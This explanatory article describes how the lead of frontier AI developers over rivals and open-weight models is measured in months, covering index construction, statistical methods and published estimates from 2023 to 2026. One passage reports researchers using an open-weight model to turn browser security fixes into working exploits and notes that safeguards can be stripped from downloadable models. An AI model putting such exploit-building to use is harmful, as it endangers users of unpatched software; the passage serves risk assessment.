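# How far the leading AI developer is ahead of its rivals and of open-weight models, 2023–2026

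## What a lead measured in months means

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time between the day one developer's model reaches a new level of ability and the day another developer's model matches it. If a company releases a model in January and nobody equals it until May, the company had a lead of four months. Research groups, investors and commentators have published estimates of this kind since March 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4. Some of the estimates concern single companies, some whole countries, and some the models that anyone can download. The best downloadable model was about three months behind in early December 2026, by the count of the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

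### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

All these estimates concern general-purpose AI, which the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The frontier is the highest capability level that any publicly available model has reached on a given date, and a frontier model is one at or very near that level. No model stays at the frontier for long. GPT-4 set it in March 2023 with a score now given as 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one number. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 174, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

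The internal frontier is the capability of a developer's best model, whether or not the developer has released it, and it can be well ahead of the public frontier. Anthropic launched its Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of a restricted security project. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out that Anthropic's employees had a model of that name from 24 February. If the two were the same model, which scaling01 does not take as certain, outsiders could not see six weeks of Anthropic's lead. Published estimates mostly compare public models and so miss such weeks.

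How capable a model is and who can obtain it are separate matters. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful output, and the finished weights hold what it has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests and receive answers through an app or a programming interface (API), and the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files, which anyone with the necessary hardware can download, run and train further. The largest models need much more than a home computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights.

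People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. In software, open source means that outsiders can see, change and redistribute the code. The equivalent for an AI model would include its training data and training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave these out, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which provides the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some licences also forbid certain uses, though a developer can do little to enforce these restrictions once the files are out.

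### The developers

Five American companies matter most in this comparison. OpenAI led in 2023. Its nearest closed rivals were Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta instead published the weights of its Llama models. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026).

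Chinese companies started well behind. Yi-34B, a strong model released in November 2023 by the Chinese start-up 01.AI, scores 117 on Epoch AI's index, nine points below GPT-4, which was released eight months earlier. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. The four most important Chinese developers in December 2026 are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and the internet company Alibaba. They are fast followers, meaning that they match the frontier within months of each advance but don't usually set it.

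| Developer | Country | Best-known closed models | Best-known open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT series | gpt-oss (2025) |
| Anthropic | US | Claude series | none |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini series | Gemma series |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | US | Grok series | Grok-1 (2024) |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark (2026) | Llama series |
| DeepSeek | China | none | V3, R1, V4-Pro |
| Moonshot AI | China | none | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
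| Z.ai | China | none | GLM series |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Max (2025) | most of the Qwen series |

Observers disagree on how many companies are at the front. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), described a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Seven weeks later, Parekh counted only two companies, leaving out Google. Neither count includes Meta or SpaceXAI. Meta, which had previously released open-weight models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 through an API only.

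### Reading the gap across and up

An invented example shows what the estimates measure. Two developers, Alder and Birch, take the same test every month. Alder's score starts at 100 and rises two points a month. Birch improves at the same rate but reaches each score five months after Alder.

| Month | Alder's score | Birch's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 110 | 100 |
| 7 | 114 | 104 |
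| 12 | 124 | 114 |
| 17 | 134 | 124 |

On a chart with time along the bottom and scores up the side, Alder's and Birch's scores form two parallel rising lines. At month 12, Birch has 114 points and Alder has 124, so the vertical distance between the lines, the score gap, is ten points. Alder reached 114 points at month 7, so the horizontal distance at that score is five months, which is both Alder's lead and Birch's lag.

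When the two score lines are straight and parallel, the score gap equals the rate of progress times the lag, so either number can be calculated from the other. At two points a month, a five-month lag is a ten-point gap. When progress changes speed, one number can change while the other stays the same. Suppose Alder begins to gain four points a month from month 12 and Birch still repeats every step five months later. At month 17 Alder has 144 points and Birch has 124. The score gap has doubled to 20, but the lag is still five months. A reader who sees only the score gap will think Birch is losing ground, but will think nothing has happened if shown only the lag.

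Another drawback of points is that they can't be compared across scales. The leading models' 174 on Epoch AI's index has no relation to the 368 that Raschka gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an Artificial Analysis index. Much of the appeal of months is that they mean the same thing on every scale, but they don't show how much better the leader's current model is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gave the gap in both months and points for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

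The lead can also seem larger or smaller depending on whether a headline gives it in performance or in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the United States and China had reached near parity in model performance. Epoch AI, with data up to late 2025, put Chinese models seven months behind on average. These reports conflict less than they seem to, because two models can have similar scores and still be months apart.

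The lag described so far, like most published lags, looks backwards. It measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A lag can also look forwards and measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If Birch slows to one point a month from month 12, its backward lag on that day is still five months, but it will need ten more months to reach 124. For Kimi K3, scaling01 put the backward gap to the American frontier at roughly four and a half to five and a half months, and projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after that model's launch. The forward figure is a forecast, so it depends on guesses about future computing power and talent as well as on the trend.

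The record of best scores also rises in steps, because developers release a new model every few weeks or months. The follower's score seldom matches one of the leader's steps exactly, so the analyst has to pick the step above or below, or fit a curve to all of them. The lag also depends on the day someone measures it. Raschka calculates that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

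### Three comparisons that go by one name

When people speak of "the gap" in AI they may have any of three pairs in mind.

One comparison is between the leading laboratory and the other closed laboratories, which all sell access to their models but keep the weights. Here the lead measures how long a company stays alone at the front. By autumn 2026 the lead was so small that who was ahead depended on the test. Benaich had Anthropic first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Google first on Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer.

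The lead of closed models over open-weight models is a separate measure. It compares the best model that customers can only rent with the best one they can download, regardless of who made them, and shows how long a capability stays under its developers' control. In Mozilla's snapshot of the Artificial Analysis ranking for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight.

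Another comparison is between the best American model and the best Chinese model, regardless of how their developers distribute them. The gap between those two models does not measure the gap between other companies in the two countries. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. So although China trailed the United States on that index, Moonshot was ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

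Comparisons by country and by access have tended to give similar results, because since 2025 both have mostly involved the same models. Epoch AI attributes the similarity to the fact that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed. Using "open" and "Chinese" as synonyms still causes several kinds of error.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the flagship open-weight release of mid-2024, so the gap between closed and open models was then largely a gap between American companies. Some open-weight models are still American. OpenAI and Google have both published weights, and on 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model. Ergo's score matched that of a closed model from about six months earlier, compared with three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government office that wants to run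 its own model but refuses Chinese software is therefore about twice as far behind the frontier as the usual figure for open-weight models suggests.

Some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an API, so it counts in a comparison of countries but not as an open-weight model in a comparison of open and closed models. A model can also go from closed to open within days. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 as a service in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until the weights were published, Kimi K3 narrowed the gap between countries but not the gap between closed and open-weight models.

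### Who needs the number

Which comparison matters depends on who is asking. Buyers want to know whether the best model is worth its price when one a few months behind in ability costs much less. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes investors' fear that cheap, capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity and ruin the leading laboratories' margins. For people who must prepare for a dangerous capability, the lag of open-weight models is a period of warning. It begins when the capability appears in a closed model, whose developer can still restrict it, and ends when an open-weight model has the same capability. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall an open-weight model's files and that users can strip out its safeguards. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, to turn security fixes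 for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Defenders would have wanted an estimate of how many months they had to prepare for this. The lead of one laboratory over all the others, or of one country over another, bears on the argument about whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A lead of a few months might matter little if AI improves slowly, and a great deal if AI begins to speed up its own development.

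## How test scores are turned into months

Estimates of a lag in months start from test scores. A single test is rarely useful for long, because once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, it no longer distinguishes them and evaluators move to a harder one. As a result, a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have hardly any tests in common. Analysts usually combine many tests into one scale, using a statistical method called item response theory, and then work out dates from that scale. Others work out dates from each test separately and average the results.

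### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it is used to rank students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Suppose model A gets 90% on an easy test and model B gets 40% on a hard one. Those percentages alone can't show which model is better, but they can be compared through a third model that took both tests. Say model C got 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. On the easy test, A's odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 and C's are 4 to 1, so A's odds are 2.25 times C's. On the hard test, B's odds are 2 to 3 and C's are 1 to 4, so B's odds are 2.67 times C's. B is therefore slightly more able than A, although its percentage is less than half as high.

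The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does the same with thousands of results. In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro based on this formula:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The letter θ (theta) stands for a model's ability, δ (delta) for a task's difficulty and p for the probability that the model solves the task. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. Evaluators see only which tasks each model solved, so they use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of successes and failures. CAISI's grid for the DeepSeek evaluation had 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Some results can be missing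 from such a grid. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only part of its cybersecurity benchmark and used the fitted formula to estimate the full score, 32%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) converts ability into points for its charts, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, as in chess ratings. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points in the May evaluation and DeepSeek V4 had 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

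Some benchmarks have many more tasks than others, so CAISI fixes how much each one counts. The May evaluation covered five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain has equal weight, as does each benchmark within a domain. Of the nine benchmarks CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4, three are mathematics contests and one, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, so among these nine the puzzles count as much as the three contests combined. This matters because DeepSeek V4 was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics, with 96 or 97% on each contest, but solved 46% of the puzzles against GPT-5.5's 79%. By July the weighting had changed again, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 listed only four domains and no test of abstract reasoning.

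CAISI gives DeepSeek V4's score a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. It judged the model similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. If the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, 28 points correspond to about two weeks of progress. The interval covers statistical error but not the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old.

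### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a close relative of CAISI's formula. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, which is its ECI, and D is a benchmark's difficulty. This formula deals with a model's percentage score on a whole benchmark, whereas CAISI's deals with single tasks. It also includes the benchmark's slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty. On ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the puzzles that CAISI used, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, it needs about 35. The frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so ARC-AGI can distinguish between frontier models for roughly a year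 and WeirdML for roughly two and a half years.

CAISI runs its tests itself. Epoch AI runs some and collects the rest from public leaderboards and developers' own reports. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with a score. Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales the results so that random guessing earns zero and a perfect score earns one. It also scales up scores on the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to correct for errors in about 40% of the problems. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example with more or less time to think, Epoch AI keeps only the best. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near either end are a poor measure of ability.

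A computer then estimates every C, D and α at once and produces a range of plausible values for each. The formula allows for a separate amount of noise in each benchmark, which is largest for scores near 50% and shrinks towards 0 and 100%. Epoch AI publishes the mean of a model's range as its ECI, together with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers' names or computing power, so a model doesn't get a higher ECI just for being newer or larger.

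The raw numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI shifts and stretches them until Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon when the index launched. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

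*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that a single number can capture a model's capabilities. This is convenient but only partly true, because a specialised model can get a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field. Epoch AI also publishes separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model might score 160 in mathematics but 155 on the general index. At 14 points a year, that difference is about four months. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its safety researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

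### Looking back from the follower's score

The most direct way to measure a lag on a given scale is to find when a closed model first reached the follower's score, as Raschka does for each major open-weight release.

For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has 151.60 points in the table that Epoch AI published with its spring 2026 analysis of open and closed models. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.21. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, so the lag is five months.

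But Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60 is an estimate. Epoch AI gives it a confidence interval from 148.44 to 159.28, and the lag would change a great deal if the true score were near either end.

| Score used for Kimi K2.6 | First closed model above it | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.44 (low end) | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 151.60 (central estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
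| 159.28 (high end) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | none |

Kimi K2.6 was almost certainly never the best public model in the index, although the high end of its interval would have put it first for three days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The table compares an optimistic score for Kimi K2.6 with central estimates for every other model, but the errors in the scores tend to go up and down together. The clearest example is GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixed at 150 points by definition but which has an interval of 146.38 to 157.62 in the same table. Much of that uncertainty is about how far to stretch the whole scale, which hardly affects the order of the models.

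Later ECI data hold the two reference models fixed, which removes this problem. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.00, with an interval from 149.37 to 152.57. Gemini 3 Pro is still the first closed model above both the central estimate and the high end, while GPT-5 is the first above the low end. The estimated lag is now between five months and a little over eight, which is still a wide range for one of the better-tested open-weight models.

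For its published average, Epoch AI accounted for the shared errors directly by using a bootstrap. It drew benchmark results at random from its full set, with repeats allowed, and refitted the index to each draw. In each refit, it compared the open-weight model with every earlier closed record-holder. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up. Epoch AI repeated this for the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the lags averaged four months. The average rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher.

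Looking back has the advantage of depending only on the order of the scores, so if every ECI were squared, Kimi K2.6 would still be five months behind. But the method is coarse, because the frontier rises in steps. Any score between GPT-5 Pro's and Gemini 3 Pro's, a range of more than three points, would have put Kimi K2.6 the same five months behind. On a straight line between those two models, Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60 falls at about 25 October 2025, which makes the lag 5.8 months. Some analysts give a range instead of a single figure, as Barry does for Epoch AI's cybersecurity scale in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

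### Starting and stopping a clock at fixed scores

Another method begins with the score instead of the follower. The analyst picks a threshold, starts a clock on the day when a closed model first reaches it, and stops the clock when an open-weight model does. Take 135 points on the ECI. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini both passed that level on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to do so, on 20 January 2025. The clock ran for 130 days. (That is also the lag that Raschka finds for DeepSeek-R1 on a different index.)

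The clock doesn't require a combined index. An analyst can set thresholds on each benchmark separately, perhaps at every five percentage points, and collect dozens of lags without assuming that one number captures ability. This also makes it easy to compare kinds of tests, such as public ones and held-out ones, whose questions are kept private so that developers can't train on them. But the analyst has to use a lot of judgement in deciding which crossings to believe, because few benchmarks have results for every important model. The measured lag will be too long if evaluators never tested the open-weight model that would have crossed first, and too short if they missed the first closed model. A strong new model may also cross several thresholds on one benchmark in a single day. If the same two models start and stop all of those clocks, the analyst should count the resulting lags as one observation.

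Each finished clock has a start date and an end date, and a chart of lags over time has to plot the lag at one of them. The 130 days are a forward-looking lag if plotted at September 2024 and a backward-looking lag if plotted at January 2025.

Forward-looking dates cause problems at the recent end of the chart, where trailing models have yet to reach many of the thresholds. In the ECI data of 1 September 2026, no open-weight model had reached 160 points, 131 days after GPT-5.5 Pro passed that mark on 23 April. The final lag will be longer, so an analyst can't record it as 131 days. Dropping only the unmatched thresholds from a forward-looking chart would also be misleading. Of the thresholds that closed models crossed in the previous three months, those already matched would all have lags under three months, so the gap would seem to be closing fast even if nothing had changed.

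Plotting each lag at the date of the open-weight release avoids this. Every threshold that an open-weight model crosses in a given month has a known lag, so the latest month is as complete as any earlier one, and the analyst can leave out thresholds that no open-weight model has crossed yet without distorting the comparison. However, the chart then can't show how long the current gaps will last. If open-weight models stopped improving, the chart would gain no new points and would look just as it did before.

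Looking for the first model to reach a score also introduces a bias. Test scores are partly luck, and the first model to reach a given score is more likely than most to have been lucky. Suppose that five closed models and one open-weight model are equally able, and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one ECI point, roughly what the September interval for Kimi K2.6 implies. On average, the best of the five closed scores will be about 1.2 points too high, while the single open-weight score will be right. At 14 points a year, that error makes the closed models look about a month further ahead than they are. The errors largely cancel if evaluators test equal numbers of closed and open-weight models, but they often test more closed ones. Looking back has the same bias, since it also depends on the first closed model to reach a score.

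### Dividing the score gap by the yearly slope

The quickest method is to divide the score gap by the rate at which the top score rises. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best non-reasoning models had improved by only six points a year. Epoch AI calculated the faster rate by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had set a record by June 2026.

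On the day of its release, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model in the table. Dividing by 14 points a year gives a lag of 5.3 months, close to the five months found by looking back. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.75 points, or 6.6 months, while the look-back lag grew by three days. A new frontier record immediately changes the estimate from division, but it changes the look-back estimate only when followers take longer than usual to reach that record.

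Epoch AI reports that open-weight models were on average eight points and four months behind in the first five months of 2026, but at 14 points a year, eight points are almost seven months. Most of the difference comes from the lenient rule behind the four-month figure, which counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in one refit out of twenty. The eight-point gap is the difference between central estimates, so it should be compared with the stricter version of the lag, which was six months. The remaining month is within the margin of error, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for the gap runs from seven to eleven points, and seven points at that pace are six months.

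Starting with OpenAI's o1, CAISI fits one straight line to the American models that beat every earlier American model and another to the Chinese models that beat every earlier Chinese model. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. The lines smooth out the jumps between models, so a single release has less effect on the lag. A band around each line shows which other straight lines would also fit the data. If the two lines aren't parallel, the lag differs from one score to another.

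The conversion is accurate only if the slope fits the period in question. Dividing by 14 points a year understates gaps from the earlier period, when the frontier rose six points a year and eight points were 16 months. For the second half of 2026, it probably makes followers seem further behind than they were. Claude Fable 5 had about 162.5 points in June, and by November Anthropic and OpenAI had both reached 174. If the June and November scores are on comparable scales, the frontier rose at nearly 28 points a year, and eight points were only three and a half months. The line that Epoch AI fitted in September passes through 168 in mid-November, and 174 is at the upper edge of its 90% prediction interval.

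### When the scale is refitted

ECI scores change even for models that nobody has retested. The fit estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so a new result can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and, with it, the score of every other model tested on that benchmark. Epoch AI says scores may shift slightly whenever it adds models or results. It has also added benchmarks. The overview page for the index still gives the number as 41, but the current list has 59.

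Small shifts in score can change the lag by months. Between the spring and September versions of the data, Kimi K2.6 went from 151.60 to 151.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro from 159.35 to 161.71. This widened the gap between them from 7.75 to 10.71 points, which adds two and a half months to the lag at 14 points a year, though neither model had changed. Scores at the top of the scale shift more easily than those in the middle because the two fixed models are at 130 and 150, and scores above 150 depend on newer, harder benchmarks with fewer results. Measured by looking back, Kimi K2.6's lag is five months in both versions, because its score stayed between those of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro after the refit.

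Threshold clocks are less stable when several models score near the threshold. At a threshold of 145 points, the refit changes both which model starts the clock and which one stops it.

| | Spring 2026 scores | September 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| First closed model to reach 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (145.07), 25 March 2025 | o3 (147.06), 16 April 2025 |
| First open-weight model to reach 145 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.81), 25 July 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.11), 6 November 2025 |
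| Time on the clock | 122 days | 204 days |

In the September scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.63 and Qwen3-235B Thinking has 144.77, so neither reaches the threshold any more. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out at the end of September 2025, misses it by a hundredth of a point. The measured lag grows from four months to nearly seven because a few scores moved by about a point or less. Averaging over many thresholds and benchmarks reduces this problem.

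Analysts can also choose an index that changes less. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, because the tests in the company's main Intelligence Index change from one version to the next.

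## How far open-weight models have trailed since 2023

Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Since the summer of 2024 they have usually been two to six months behind the best closed models, though the lag changes with each release. TIME reported an early estimate of the lag in November 2024, and the latest estimate is from 3 December 2026.

| Published | Source | Measure | Lag |
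|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | Benchmarks and training compute, models since 2018 | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average for 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Trend in time horizons | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, best open-weight model on 3 December | 93 days |
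| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, best American open-weight model on 3 December | 177 days |

### The long wait for GPT-4

For the 2024 estimate, Epoch AI compared hundreds of notable models released since 2018 by their benchmark results and the computing power used to train them. Ben Cottier, who led the work, told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones about a year later. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, matched the original GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

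A year later, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at only three months. The average was low because closed models improved so little after GPT-4. In the new calculation, open-weight models still took about 14 months to match GPT-4, which DeepSeek-V2 did in May 2024. But GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of June 2024, scores 130, a gain of four points in 15 months. An open-weight model that passed GPT-4 was therefore already close to the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128, which Epoch AI rated as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the difference was within the margin of error. By that count, open-weight models had no lag for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024.

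So the same Llama model was 16 months behind by one estimate, level by another, and 71 days behind by Raschka's. The 16 months are counted from the release of GPT-4, which Llama had overtaken by the end of that period. The 71 days are counted from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which scored within half a point of Llama on the ECI.

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI described the lag as a window in which policymakers and laboratories could assess new capabilities before open models had them. That window could be much shorter than a year. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 reached the level of OpenAI's first reasoning models 130 days after their release.

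### Three months, four months and seven months

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of the average lag was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it reported an average of four months for the year so far and described this as slightly larger than before. The two figures don't show that open-weight models were falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed how it took the average. The October figure averaged the lag measured at each score, while the May figure averaged the lag measured on each day.

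Both averages have known biases. In October 2025, several recent open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had too few test results to get an ECI, so the latest gap looked larger than it was. The May figure probably understates the gap, because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

Epoch AI has also measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and looked back to the last day when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and every model at the frontier was American. The lag was never shorter than four months and peaked at 14 in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By mid-December 2025, no Chinese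 model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag had grown back to eight months.

The average lags of seven months for Chinese models and three months for open-weight models seem hard to reconcile, since most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese by 2025. Part of the explanation is that Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, closed the gap between open and closed models in the summer of 2024 but didn't reduce China's lag. The averaging method also matters. The wait for a model to match GPT-4 lasted more than a year, so it weighs heavily in a daily average. It counted for less when Epoch AI averaged over scores, because it covered only a few index points.

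Open-weight models trail by a similar amount on the ECI and on time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, fitted trend lines to time-horizon data from the research group METR and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. On those lines, the best closed model's time horizon is 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model's. If the closed model's time horizon is 12 hours, the open-weight model's is about seven.

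Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, announced at the launch of its first report in July 2026 that open models were "no longer playing catch-up". Its advocacy shows more in such headlines than in its estimate of the lag, which is slightly longer than Epoch AI's four months.

### How the lag grows between releases

Averages hide a pattern like the teeth of a saw. The lag drops on the day someone releases a better open-weight model. It then grows by a day every day until the next such release, whatever the closed developers do in the meantime. Moonshot AI's last two big releases show a full cycle:

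| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Kimi K3, on the day its weights came out | 95 days |
| 3 November | Kimi K3 | 194 days |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Raschka gives the lags of 95, 64 and 93 days. The 194-day figure is an extrapolation that assumes Moonshot kept to its planned date of 27 July and nobody released a better open-weight model than Kimi K3 in the following 14 weeks. The planned date is consistent with the 95-day lag, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 95 days earlier. The second assumption is plausible, at least for China. The commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a quiet spell after Kimi K3 in which Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which favour speed and low cost over maximum ability.

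On these figures, the average lag from 27 July to 3 December was 129 days, or a little over four months, although the lags on the two release days were only about three months and two months. Lists of release-day lags therefore make open-weight models look closer than they are on an ordinary day. This is one reason yaroslavvb puts DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind in spring 2026, while Epoch AI's daily average was four months even under its lenient rule.

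The pattern is easy to misread in news reports. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in its headline that Moonshot had done so "within 93 days". Kimi K3.1 Pro's open weights trailed the American model, Claude Fable 5.1, by 64 days, and the other 29 days passed after the weights were published. China's lag behind Claude Fable 5.1 was shorter, at 52 days, because Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights.

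The gap in points also rises and falls, but it grows in jumps, when closed developers release better models. At the end of April 2026, the best open-weight models were six points behind on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Kimi K3, whose weights had not yet been released, three points behind Claude Fable 5. After a run of American releases in September and October, the gap was 12 points. Artificial Analysis expected the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to cut it to three again, as 佘 reported. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 55 points for the model and 58 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

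By 4 December, EconoTimes put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 or 12 points behind, up from three. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime explains some of the increase, but the index had also changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points on version 4.3.2, which combined ten tests, while Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page uses version 5.0.1, which combines nine. Some of the nine are new or harder, so better closed models can't explain the whole increase.

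### Is the gap closing?

In June 2026 people were sharing a chart on Twitter in which open-weight models' lag on the Intelligence Index had shrunk steadily since the summer of 2024. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the lags and extended it. The line reached zero on about 3 December 2026, when the best open-weight model would be as good as the best closed one. Dborin, who had a commercial interest in the subject as a founder of the AI infrastructure company Doubleword, didn't take the date seriously. The article then repeats the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The average lag across them stayed at just under five months for the whole period.

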